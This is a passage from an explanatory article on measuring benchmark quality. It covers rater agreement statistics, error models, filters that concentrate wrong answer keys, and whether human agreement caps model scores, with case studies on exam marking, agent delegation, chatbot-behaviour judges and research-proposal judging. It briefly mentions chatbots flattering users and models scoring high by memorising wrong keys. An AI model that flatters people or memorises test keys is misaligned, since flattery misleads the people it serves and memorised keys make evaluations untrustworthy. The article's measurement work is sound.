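| 30% | 67% | 31.9% |
| 94% | 3% | 100% |

Two raters who agree on 94 percent of items can therefore have an average accuracy of at most 97 percent, but the agreement rate sets no useful lower limit. The last row is absurd for an ordinary benchmark, but a builder who has only the agreement rate cannot rule out the second or third.

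Shared training can cause shared mistakes, just as a shared source can. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a 1988 review of medical classification, Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients. This raises agreement, so anyone who assumes they err independently will underestimate their error rates. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe raters who marked names in a text and tended to miss the same hard ones.

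Differences in difficulty have this effect even when raters share no source and no misconception. Suppose two raters know the answer to 88 percent of the items and each guess by coin toss on the other 12 percent. They will agree on 94 percent of the items and both be wrong on 3 percent, as in the second row of the table. Each rater's true accuracy is 94 percent, but the formula for independent errors gives 96.9 percent.

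On items with many possible answers, whether a majority answer must be correct depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove that if no more than half of the people who get an item wrong give the same wrong answer, then any answer given by more than half of everyone must be right. If everyone who errs makes the same error, no majority is large enough to guarantee that the answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban also tested AI models on charts. When a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer typically made up between two thirds and three quarters of all the wrong answers. People may err in more varied ways, but a question with one tempting wrong answer would produce the same pattern.

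### Estimating each rater's error rate

A third rater makes it possible to estimate accuracies separately, provided that errors are independent. For two-option items, Platanios and colleagues solve three equations, one for each pair of raters. In a convenient form, each equation is:

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 93.2 percent of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 88.4 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 86.0 percent. The right-hand sides are then 0.864, 0.768 and 0.720. For rater 1, we multiply the two values that involve that rater, divide by the third and take the square root: √(0.864 × 0.768 / 0.720) = 0.96, so a₁ is 98 percent. The same steps give 95 percent for rater 2 and 90 percent for rater 3, all without an answer key.

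*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects that accuracy on a finite set of items is a ratio of whole numbers, so a formula that can return an irrational square root cannot be an exact solution. This is correct but matters little to someone who only wants an estimate. Shared errors are a far bigger problem. Suppose three raters are each right on 90 percent of two-option items, but raters 2 and 3 always give the same answer because they use the same website. Each of them agrees with rater 1 on 82 percent of the items. The method then rates raters 2 and 3 as perfect and rater 1 as 82 percent accurate. In a thesis on such models, Torrance (1994) also found that they underestimated the error rates of dependent raters and overestimated those of independent ones.

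If errors are not assumed to be independent, three raters yield four equations with seven unknowns. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. Their estimates came within a few points of the true accuracy on two datasets, but other solutions fit the agreement rates equally well. Their method would give the wrong accuracies in the website example, where complete independence fits the three agreement rates perfectly.

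The best-known model of this kind, from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), is older and more general. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate the errors in patient records without knowing the true entries. In their data, as Walter and Irwig describe them, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the five rated each patient three times.

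The Dawid and Skene model assumes that every item has one true category. Each rater has an error matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label to items of each true category. To fit the model, a computer starts with a provisional category for each item, often the majority label, and estimates every rater's error matrix as if those categories were correct. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that each category is the true one for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

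The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20 percent of items belong to category 1 and 80 percent to category 2. Two raters label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. The first two raters often mislabel category 2 items as 1, in 40 and 30 percent of cases, while the third mislabels only 10 percent of category 1 items as 2. The two possibilities have these weights:

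- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Dividing each weight by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 11 percent, although two of the three raters chose it.

#### Three radiologists who agree 94 percent of the time

Walter and Irwig apply the two-category version of this model to a real case. Three radiologists independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three saw none in 1,513 men, all three saw it in 34, and they disagreed on the other 145. Based on the published counts, the three pairs of radiologists agreed on 93.4, 96.0 and 93.4 percent of the men, an average of 94.3 percent.

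| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among healthy men | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases among affected men | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Overall accuracy, calculated from these rates | 97.7% | 94.8% | 97.7% |

The average accuracy is about 96.7 percent, close to what the simple formula predicts for 94 percent agreement. But only an estimated 5.4 percent of the men had the condition, and the radiologists missed between about a quarter and a third of them. (These miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.) Similarly, if few questions in a yes-or-no benchmark have "yes" as the correct answer, raters could be 97 percent accurate overall and still get a large share of those questions wrong.

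Treating the majority as the truth makes the radiologists look better, with miss rates of 14.5, 25.0 and 15.8 percent. Each radiologist helps form that majority, and a case that two of them miss counts as healthy.

Walter and Irwig point out that radiologists 1 and 3 may be more skilled than radiologist 2, or may simply make the same mistakes. Data from three raters cannot distinguish these explanations, because the model has seven unknowns and the raters' answers provide only seven independent counts, leaving none to test the model. Four raters provide fifteen counts for nine unknowns, which permits a test of independence. However, the test may miss real dependence, and a poor fit can have other causes.

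#### What the model assumes

The estimates are only as good as four assumptions:

- Every item has exactly one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) identifies this as the model's central conflict with research that treats the spread of human answers as information. Given an ambiguous item, the model still looks for a single truth and treats every other answer as an error.
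- Once the true answer is fixed, raters err independently. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), this essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention, with no bias related to the content. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) has an example with three AI judges, two of them closely related. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label there even when it has each judge's true error rates.
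- Items of the same category are equally hard. Passonneau and Carpenter concede that adding difficulty would be more realistic, and left it out to keep the model simple.
- Raters are better than chance, or at least enough of them are. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build this into their software as a starting assumption that raters are right about 60 percent of the time.

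When its assumptions roughly hold, the Dawid and Skene model is clearly better than counting votes. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), a majority vote of three raters recovered 81.2 percent of the true labels, and the model recovered 88.2 percent. Two of the twelve simulated raters were adversarial, meaning they did worse than chance. When mediocre raters replaced those two, the model's advantage shrank from 7.0 percentage points to 3.3.

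Passonneau and Carpenter tried the model on real data, collecting up to 25 crowd labels for each use of 45 English words. Raters chose the dictionary sense of the word in its sentence. For "ask", trained raters had agreed only 45 percent of the time, yet the model assigned a probability of at least 99 percent to one sense in 83 percent of the sentences. Many raters can therefore produce a confident label even when two raters often disagree. That confidence still depends on the four assumptions, and 25 people who misread a definition in the same way would also produce a probability near 100 percent. For "meet", most crowd workers often chose one sense where the trained raters had chosen another. The next edition of the dictionary dropped the sense that the workers had preferred, so the problem may have been the list of senses more than either group of raters.

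The full model also fits multiple-choice benchmarks badly. The label "thickening" means the same thing on every X-ray, but option C means something different in every question, so a rater's habit of confusing B with C is usually meaningless. A simpler version with one accuracy per rater would make more sense for these benchmarks.

### From a dataset average to a single item

All the rates so far are averages over a dataset, so they don't show how disagreement is spread across items. If 94 percent of all human answers match the key, it could be that 94 percent of people would give the keyed answer to each item, and the keys may all be fine. It could also be that everyone gives the keyed answer to 94 percent of the items and nobody gives it to the other 6 percent, and then the builder should inspect the keys for that 6 percent immediately.

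Distinguishing these cases takes more than one answer per item, but only the mismatched items need a second answer. Out of 1,000 items, about 60 will have a first answer that doesn't match the key. If a new person answers those 60, about 56 of the new answers will match the key in the first case and none will in the second. Real datasets lie somewhere in between, and 60 extra answers are enough to show roughly where.

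Many builders apply a rule to each item instead of relying on an average. Under the rule in *Humanity's First Exam*, an item passes if at least three of four people give the keyed answer. If a share p of the relevant population would give that answer, and the four people are independent draws from it, the item passes with probability

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The first term covers the four ways exactly one person can differ from the key, and the second covers the case where everyone matches it. The table compares this rule with others.

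| People who would give the keyed answer | One of one | Two of three | Three of four | Four of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 48% | 13% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 74% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 66% |
| 97% | 97% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 89% |

An item whose key 40 percent of adults reject passes the three-of-four rule almost half the time. Under a majority vote of three raters, 65 percent of such items pass. Requiring all four raters to match the key would reject most of them, but it would also reject a third of the items that 90 percent of people answer as keyed.

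The raters who pass an item also tend to match its key more often than new raters would. Among items with p = 60 percent that pass the three-of-four rule, the original four raters matched the key 82 percent of the time on average, while four new raters would match it only 60 percent of the time. For the same reason, the 90.8 percent accuracy on the final seeds of *Humanity's First Exam* is probably somewhat higher than a new panel would achieve.

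The variable p measures how popular the keyed answer is, and popularity is a poor substitute for truth on the items where a check would be most useful. A key that repeats a misconception held by 90 percent of adults passes 95 percent of the time, while a correct key that only 30 percent of adults know passes 8 percent of the time. The rule works well against keys that are wrong in ways few people share, such as typing errors. If only 10 percent of people would give the keyed answer, the item has a 0.4 percent chance of passing.

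### Sampling error

A builder who checks only a sample of items also has to allow for sampling error. For a simple random sample of n items with an observed rate r, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). SimpleQA's 944 matches in 1,000 questions give 1.96 × √(0.944 × 0.056 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, so the interval runs from 93.0 to 95.8 percent. Because the sample covers almost a quarter of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the margin for the agreement rate on that full set is slightly smaller, about 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious bound that does not rely on the normal approximation and gives a margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 items.

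A sample of 100 items with the same rate would have a margin of error of 4.5 points, so a threshold of 94 percent is a weak safeguard at that size. A dataset with a true agreement rate of 90 percent would meet the threshold in about 12 percent of such samples, but almost never in a sample of 1,000.

Passonneau and Carpenter complained that researchers rarely published confidence intervals with agreement statistics, and James still lists reporting them as a practice to encourage. The intervals are also easy to get wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter give a 95 percent interval of roughly 74 to 86 percent for a rater who gets 80 of 100 items right, but the usual formula gives 72 to 88 percent.

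These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of items. Another rater might have used different websites or read more carefully, and asking the same rater more questions would not reveal that. A larger sample makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but does not reduce the effect of shared errors.

### How filters concentrate wrong keys

Filters that keep only the items models fail, such as those of SimpleQA and *Humanity's First Exam*, raise the share of wrong keys, as the earlier example of 1,000 draft questions showed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses a short formula for this effect:

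share of wrong keys after the filter = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong keys before the filter, c is the share of wrong-key items that survive it, and f is the share of all items that survive. The filter raises the share of wrong keys whenever c is larger than f.

Suppose a benchmark builder drafts 10,000 items, 300 of them with wrong keys, and keeps only the items where a model's answer doesn't match the key. If the model correctly answers 95 percent of the sound items and never matches a wrong key, the builder keeps 485 sound items and all 300 bad ones, so 38 percent of the remaining items have wrong keys. If human reviewers then catch 80 percent of the wrong keys and mistakenly discard 5 percent of the sound items, 60 bad items and about 461 sound ones remain, and 11.5 percent of the finished benchmark has wrong keys. Without the model filter, the same human check would have reduced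 the share of wrong keys from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent.

All of these inputs are invented. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Wrong keys after the filter | Wrong keys after the human check |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 38% | 11.5% |
| Model right on 80% of sound items | 13% | 3.2% |
| Model right on 99% of sound items | 76% | 39% |
| Model matches half of the wrong keys | 24% | 6.1% |
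| Human check catches 50% of wrong keys | 38% | 25% |
| Human check discards 30% of sound items | 38% | 15% |

With a better model, fewer sound items survive, so bad items make up a larger share of those that remain. This is a problem for anyone who builds hard benchmarks with the newest models. The figure of 80 percent for the human check may also be too high, since a mistake that the question writer shares with most raters will pass the check.

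The share of wrong keys also depends on the exact form of the filter. SimpleQA required only one of four models to fail. If four models were each right on 95 percent of the sound items and erred independently, about 18.5 percent of the sound items would pass such a filter, and 14 percent of all items that passed would have wrong keys, instead of 38 percent. Real models often fail on the same items, so the true share would lie between 14 and 38 percent.

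Guo measured how concentrated wrong labels are among the images that classifiers get wrong, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have relabelled twice. By the more thorough relabelling, 11.1 percent of the 50,000 validation images had wrong labels. The share was 28 percent among the images that one standard image classifier got wrong, and 61 percent among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Those 1,892 images included only about a fifth of all the wrongly labelled images, but an even smaller share of the correctly labelled ones.

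The same experiment shows that the illustration's assumption about wrong keys is too pessimistic for a single model. A typical classifier was marked wrong on only about half of the mislabelled images because it reproduced the wrong label on the rest, which corresponds to the fourth row of the table. Language models might match wrong keys more or less often, depending on how many of the keys' mistakes also occur in their training data.

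A careful human check after the filter can undo the damage. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from the images that a classifier had failed. One annotator, working blind, found wrong labels on 10 percent of the images that could be decided, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. ImageNet-Hard also used a failure filter, and its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. Even so, Guo found that 32 percent of the benchmark's images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

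## Whether human agreement limits what a model can score

The idea that human agreement limits a model's score is older than today's benchmarks. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) estimated how well a program could decide which sense of a word a writer meant, such as whether "sentence" meant a string of words or a punishment. Their lower bound was the accuracy of a program that always picks a word's most common sense, about 75 percent. Their upper bound was the rate at which human judges agreed, 96.8 percent in their own experiment. They knew this rate depended heavily on the instructions, because an earlier study had found only 68 percent agreement under other conditions.

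The original assumption was only that unreliable human judgements limit how well researchers can measure a program's performance, which does not settle how often the program is right. People later repeated a stronger claim, that if humans agree on only 94 percent of the items, nobody should expect a computer to do better.

About a decade later, in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky made the narrower claim that their annotators' scores were effectively an upper bound for any system trained on those annotators' data. The annotators were seven computer science students who marked simple noun phrases in newspaper sentences, and the researchers trained a program on each student's work. Each student then marked 100 more sentences, which the researchers compared with the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. The students scored between 83.9 and 92.9 on the F-measure, which combines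 the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the student marked.

They did not mean that the limit applied to all programs. A program trained on the Treebank itself had already scored 92.0, higher than five of the seven students. Even the narrower claim holds only for some kinds of error. If a student always leaves "about" out of the phrase "about $8", the program learns to do the same. If the student usually includes it but sometimes omits it at random, a program with enough examples will mostly learn the correct rule. Psychologists had seen this effect by 1970. Xu and colleagues recount that researchers trained simple statistical models to imitate experts' predictions, and the models then predicted new cases better than the experts did.

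### A perfect model and imperfect raters

Suppose that two raters are each right on 90 percent of two-option items and err independently. They agree on 82 percent of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect model matches either rater whenever that rater is right, which is 90 percent of the time, so it exceeds the supposed ceiling of 82 percent. A model that is right on 95 percent of the items and errs independently of the raters also exceeds it, matching each rater on 86 percent.

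The gap between the perfect model's score and the raters' agreement grows when several raters make the key together. A majority of three such raters is right on 97.2 percent of the items, so the model scores 97.2 percent against their key. The same model scores 99.1 percent against a key made by five raters, though the raters still agree with each other only 82 percent of the time.

If raters share mistakes, a perfect model can also score below their agreement rate. Suppose two raters agree on 94 percent of the items, including 10 percent of all items where both are wrong, and one of them is right whenever they disagree. Their average accuracy is 87 percent, so a perfect model would match them only 87 percent of the time on average. A researcher who treated the agreement rate as the maximum possible score would wrongly conclude that this model could gain another 7 points.

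The ceiling fails even for subjective items that have no true answer. Suppose that 70 percent of people call a comment offensive and 30 percent don't. Two people drawn at random will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always answers "offensive" will match a random person 70 percent of the time. In general, if the shares of people giving each answer are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

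agreement = p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ largest share

because replacing one factor in each square with the largest share can only increase the sum, and the shares add up to 1. A model that gives the most common answer to every item therefore matches a random person at least as often as two random people match each other. For the best possible predictor, human agreement is a floor.

If items have two options and average agreement between raters is g, the best possible score against a random rater lies between g and (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2. The upper end applies when opinion splits in the same proportion on every item, and the lower end when raters are either unanimous or evenly divided on each item. Agreement of 82 percent gives a range of 82 to 90 percent, and agreement of 94 percent gives 94 to 96.9 percent.

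#### Evidence from published systems and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, documented how widely researchers in biomedical language processing assumed that agreement among raters limits a system's score. They then compared published agreement rates with published system scores on the same kinds of task, and found that some systems scored above the raters' agreement rate. These results refute a strict limit. They are weaker evidence that those systems were more accurate than people, because systems are often scored against a key that raters have discussed and corrected, while the agreement rate comes from the raters' uncorrected answers.

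Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher knows every rater's true behaviour. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated raters who applied their own classification rules with some random error, and trained models on the resulting labels. If a model's form was suited to learning the underlying pattern, it could agree with a rater more often than two raters agreed with each other, especially when the raters were noisy and followed different rules. Richie and colleagues suggest that earlier systems stayed below human agreement because their form was unsuitable, which would explain why the ceiling looked plausible for so long.

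### The square-root bound

Even if human agreement doesn't limit what a model can score, a particular model may not be more accurate than its raters. Xu and colleagues propose a way to test this using only the raters' answers and the model's. The test compares the highest accuracy the raters could have with the lowest accuracy the model could have.

Their limit for the raters starts from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Agreement is therefore at least as high as the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that raters are *positively correlated*, meaning that one rater is at least as likely to be right when the other is. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives the theorem:

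average rater accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

The mean here includes each rater paired with themselves, which counts as an agreement of 1. With K raters and an average agreement of g between different raters, the bound is √((1 + (K − 1)g) / K).

| Number of raters | Bound at 82% agreement | Bound at 94% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 97.3% |
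| Very many | 90.6% | 97.0% |

Shared mistakes don't violate this bound, because they raise agreement without raising accuracy and so leave the raters' true accuracy further below it. The assumption would fail for raters with complementary knowledge, such as one who knows only law and another who knows only chemistry. On a benchmark that covers both subjects, each would tend to be right where the other is wrong.

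With few raters, the earlier limit from counting disagreements is tighter, and it needs no assumption about correlation. Its general form is (1 + g) / 2, which gives the same 97 percent at 94 percent agreement for any number of raters. The square-root bound is tighter only with more than 4 / (1 − g) raters, which at 94 percent agreement means at least 67. Xu and colleagues also suggest leaving out the self-pairs, which gives √g, or about 96.95 percent, for any number of raters. This version is only an approximation, because raters' average accuracy can exceed it. If one of two raters is perfect and the other is right on 94 percent of the items, they agree on 94 percent and their average accuracy is 97 percent.

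#### Showing that a model beats its raters

Xu and colleagues use the share of items on which the model matches the raters' combined label, usually a majority vote, as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. This share understates the model's accuracy if, on the items where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If the share is higher than the upper limit for the raters, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

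In the example of three raters who are each right 90 percent of the time, the upper limit for the raters is 93.8 percent. A perfect model scores 97.2 percent and passes. A model that is right on 95 percent of the items is clearly better than the raters, but it would match the majority label on only 92.5 percent of them and fail. A model needs a true accuracy of about 96.4 percent to pass, or 93.4 percent if the counting limit of 91 percent is used instead.

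A finite sample needs a safety margin. Xu and colleagues add one amount, tᵤ, to the squared limit for the raters and subtract another, tₗ, from the model's score. If the two limits still don't overlap, the confidence that the model is better is at least

1 − exp(−2Ntᵤ²) − exp(−2Ntₗ²)

where N is the number of items. With equal margins, even the perfect model in this example would need about 3,750 items to reach 95 percent confidence. On 1,000 items, the same results would give only about 25 percent.

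Xu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, under their assumptions, some models for sentiment classification and for judging whether one sentence follows from another were probably superhuman. "Superhuman" here means better than the average single rater, which is easy to achieve where raters were careless. Their assumption about the model is the more doubtful one. Guo found that image classifiers reproduced the wrong label on about half of the mislabelled images in ImageNet, so they gave the correct label on at most about half. A model trained on the same sources that the key's writers used could easily match wrong answers more often, and those matches would count as evidence of skill.

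### The limits that remain

Errors in the key limit a truthful model's score. If 3 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 97 percent. SimpleQA's builders found real faults in 2.8 percent of the questions they sampled. If those were all the faults, a perfect model would score about 97.2 percent, or more, because many faulty questions have a defensible key that the model might also choose. The third trainer's 94.4 percent is well below that, so it is a poor guide to how high a model can score.

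Wrong keys don't limit the score of a model that reproduces them. A model can score 100 percent on a benchmark with 3 percent wrong keys if the questions and keys were in its training data. A score well above what a model could reach by answering correctly is therefore a sign that it memorised the keys or makes the same errors they contain.

If a benchmark scores a model against the recorded answers of two people, their agreement sets an exact limit on its score. The model can match both people where they agree but only one of them where they differ, so its average match is at most (1 + g) / 2, where g is the share of items on which they agree. If they agree on 94 percent of the items, the ceiling is 97 percent rather than 94. The same formula limits the raters' average accuracy, because the correct answers are also a single set compared with theirs.

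#### The spread of human answers

On subjective items, the limit depends on how people's answers are distributed. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated this limit for GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 short texts that raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". If the correct answer is whatever a randomly chosen rater says, a model does best by giving the most common label for each text. If 60 percent of raters would call a text angry, a model that answers "angry" is still wrong 40 percent of the time. The *Bayes error* is the average of this unavoidable error over all texts.

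A better-known route to such a limit is Fano's inequality, which works from *entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). If there are K possible labels and a model's error rate is e, then

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a two-way split into e and 1 − e. Suppose that there are seven emotions and raters split 60, 20 and 20 percent between three of them. The entropy is 1.37 bits, and the inequality then requires an error rate of at least 23 percent. The exact minimum is 40 percent. Fano's limit is therefore correct but loose, and Inoshita reports it alongside the exact Bayes error, on which the main result rests. With only two labels, the two methods give the same limit.

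Nobody knows how opinion on each text is truly split. GoEmotions has an average of 3.4 raters per text, and small panels understate disagreement. If opinion on a text is split 70 to 30, three raters will all give the same label 37 percent of the time, and the text will look unanimous. The unavoidable error for such texts is 30 percent, but estimates calculated directly from three raters' labels would average 21 percent. Careless raters have the opposite effect, because random answers make a clear text look ambiguous.

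Inoshita dealt with this by comparing several estimates. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimated unavoidable error was 25.8 percent when calculated directly from the labels, 39.1 percent with a correction for small panels, and 19.7 percent after a statistical model removed probable carelessness. A standard classifier had an error rate of 38.8 percent on the same categories. The unavoidable share of that error ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the estimate. A share above 100 percent is impossible because a classifier's unavoidable error can't exceed its total error. Inoshita treats the upper figure as a warning about the estimate, not as evidence that the classifier is superhuman.

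The only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about 33 percent of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. For seven categories, the cautious estimate was 15.0 of the 38.8 points of error, or 38.6 percent, and changes to the settings lowered that share to about 34 percent. Similar estimates for offensive language and irony were 41 and 36 percent. These limits apply to one group of raters, one set of labels and models that see only the text. A different group of raters might agree more, and a model that could hear the speaker's voice might predict the labels better.

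The limit also depends on how many raters make the key. For a comment that 70 percent of people call offensive, the best possible score is 70 percent against a single rater and 78 percent against the majority vote of three. With 101 raters, it is almost 100 percent. A larger panel makes the majority label easier to predict, even though 30 percent of people still disagree with it.

In *TasteBench* (2026), untrained volunteers rated foods, and their individual ratings barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077). The median volunteer still picked the product that the rest of the panel preferred in 65.0 percent of pairs, and the best model did so in 66.1 percent. *TasteBench* uses the consistency between the product rankings of two halves of the panel, which was 0.825, as an approximate ceiling for models. This is a more sensible ceiling than individual agreement because the model has to predict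 the panel's average.

### Comparing models with human agreement

Recent studies compare how well models agree with humans and how well humans agree with each other. Their results vary, partly because some tasks are harder for models and partly because the studies make the comparison in different ways, which can reverse the conclusion.

#### GCSE marking

Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that British students take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The researchers then asked models to mark the answers, giving them the question and the mark scheme. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four marks counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

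In all three subject areas, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. The last column gives a rough estimate of the agreement an ideal marker could reach with the examiners. It is the square root of the examiners' agreement with each other, assuming their errors were independent and equally large.

| Subject | Between the examiners | Best model with the examiners | Ideal marker |
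|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The models do better than a second examiner would, but they may still fall short of the ideal. Their result is also what one would expect from a marker without individual quirks. When an examiner having a harsh day disagrees with a colleague, a model that gives the mark most examiners would settle on stays close to both.

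The study has some weaknesses. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which produced the mock exams, and they picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results, which slightly overstates that model's performance. The English result rests on only eight questions, and the confidence interval for the lead in maths extends down to zero. The researchers also acknowledge that two examiners can't represent all examiners. However, they ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the models may be capable of more.

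#### Whether an AI agent should ask first

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how accurately models classify scenarios by whether an AI agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer science students labelled 156 scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, matched the majority label 73.4 percent of the time. Each student, compared with the other two, matched between 73.8 and 79.8 percent of the time.

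The figures that seem to put the model just short of the humans cover different sets of scenarios. Each student's figure covers only the 99 to 107 scenarios on which the other two agreed, while the model's covers all 149, including 70 on which the students split two to one. The model matched 83.5 percent of the labels on the unanimous scenarios and 62.0 percent on the split ones. Pochampally therefore writes that the human range is "not a ceiling on achievable agreement".

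Pairwise figures from the same study support the opposite conclusion. On average across all 156 scenarios, the students agreed with each other 65.6 percent of the time, and the model agreed with them 67.2 percent of the time. This lead comes from one student, whom the model matched on 78.8 percent of the scenarios, more often than either classmate did. The model matched another student on only 57.3 percent. With only three raters, whether the model appears to exceed human agreement depends on which raters were chosen.

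Pochampally also wrote a crude rule based on words that suggest risk or missing information. It matched 69.1 percent of the majority labels, a higher share than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one important feature, such as whether a deletion could be undone. The models responded as intended in 46 to 71 percent of the pairs. Pochampally designed the rule after seeing the benchmark, so its score can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, but the result shows that a method can come close to human agreement while ignoring much of what people care about.

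#### AI judges of chatbot behaviour

Many benchmarks now use a model as the grader, and their builders check its grades against people's. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide whether chatbots' replies broke rules against behaviour such as flattery or pretending to have a body. To check the grader, two people labelled each of 90 replies. They agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time, and the grader agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time. In a second check of 180 replies, the figures were 86.7 and 82.2 percent.

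A judge that matched both people wherever they agreed would have scored 94.4 percent in the first check and 93.3 percent in the second. The actual judge scored about 8 and 11 points below these limits, so it had much more room to improve than its gaps of 2 and 4.5 points to human agreement suggest.

The results also differ widely between rules, which the averages don't show. The judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other on three of the nine rules, including the one against expressing emotions (92.5 versus 85.0 percent). On flattery, it agreed with them 70 percent of the time, while they agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Each rule had only 20 replies, so one changed human label can move human agreement by 5 points. The gap on flattery is still large enough to take seriously, especially since two other AI judges each agreed with people just 65 percent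 of the time.

#### Judging research proposals

People clearly outperformed models on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice in 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most of the other models scored close to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

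Each label in *TASTE* is the preference of a single researcher who had discussed the two proposals with a colleague, reported strong confidence and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance using the scores of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. Often, none of these researchers had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each at random from those available and compared the two. These comparisons agreed with the labels on 77 percent of the 85 pairs without a tie. They think this estimate is slightly too low, because some people give higher scores than others. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

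The selection of items matters at least as much as the method. Researchers choosing between proposals for the same research question agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance, when preferences at every level of confidence were counted. After discussion, agreement among strongly confident preferences was 68 percent. Anyone who took 53 percent as the ceiling would have concluded that the skill couldn't be measured.

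The 77 percent isn't a ceiling either. If the researcher who supplied each label were typical of the group, the earlier formula would put the best possible score between 77 and 87 percent. This range is only a guide, because the judgements were unusually confident. The models' scores are uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so *TASTE* is much better at showing that most models lag behind researchers than at ranking the models. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so experts who took more time and care might agree more often.

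Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. The lowest-scoring model got about 41 percent. A model that guesses on 92 pairs can score that low by chance, so the result doesn't mean that the model systematically prefers worse proposals.

### When human agreement is a useful reference point

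Human agreement is most useful for deciding whether a model can replace one of the raters. An exam board that already has two people mark each paper can compare a model with a second examiner, provided that both mark the same papers and the board uses the same statistic for both. The board should also check for bias, because models in the GCSE study that had similar agreement on English essays differed in how harshly they marked, and a consistently harsh marker can lower every student's result by a grade.

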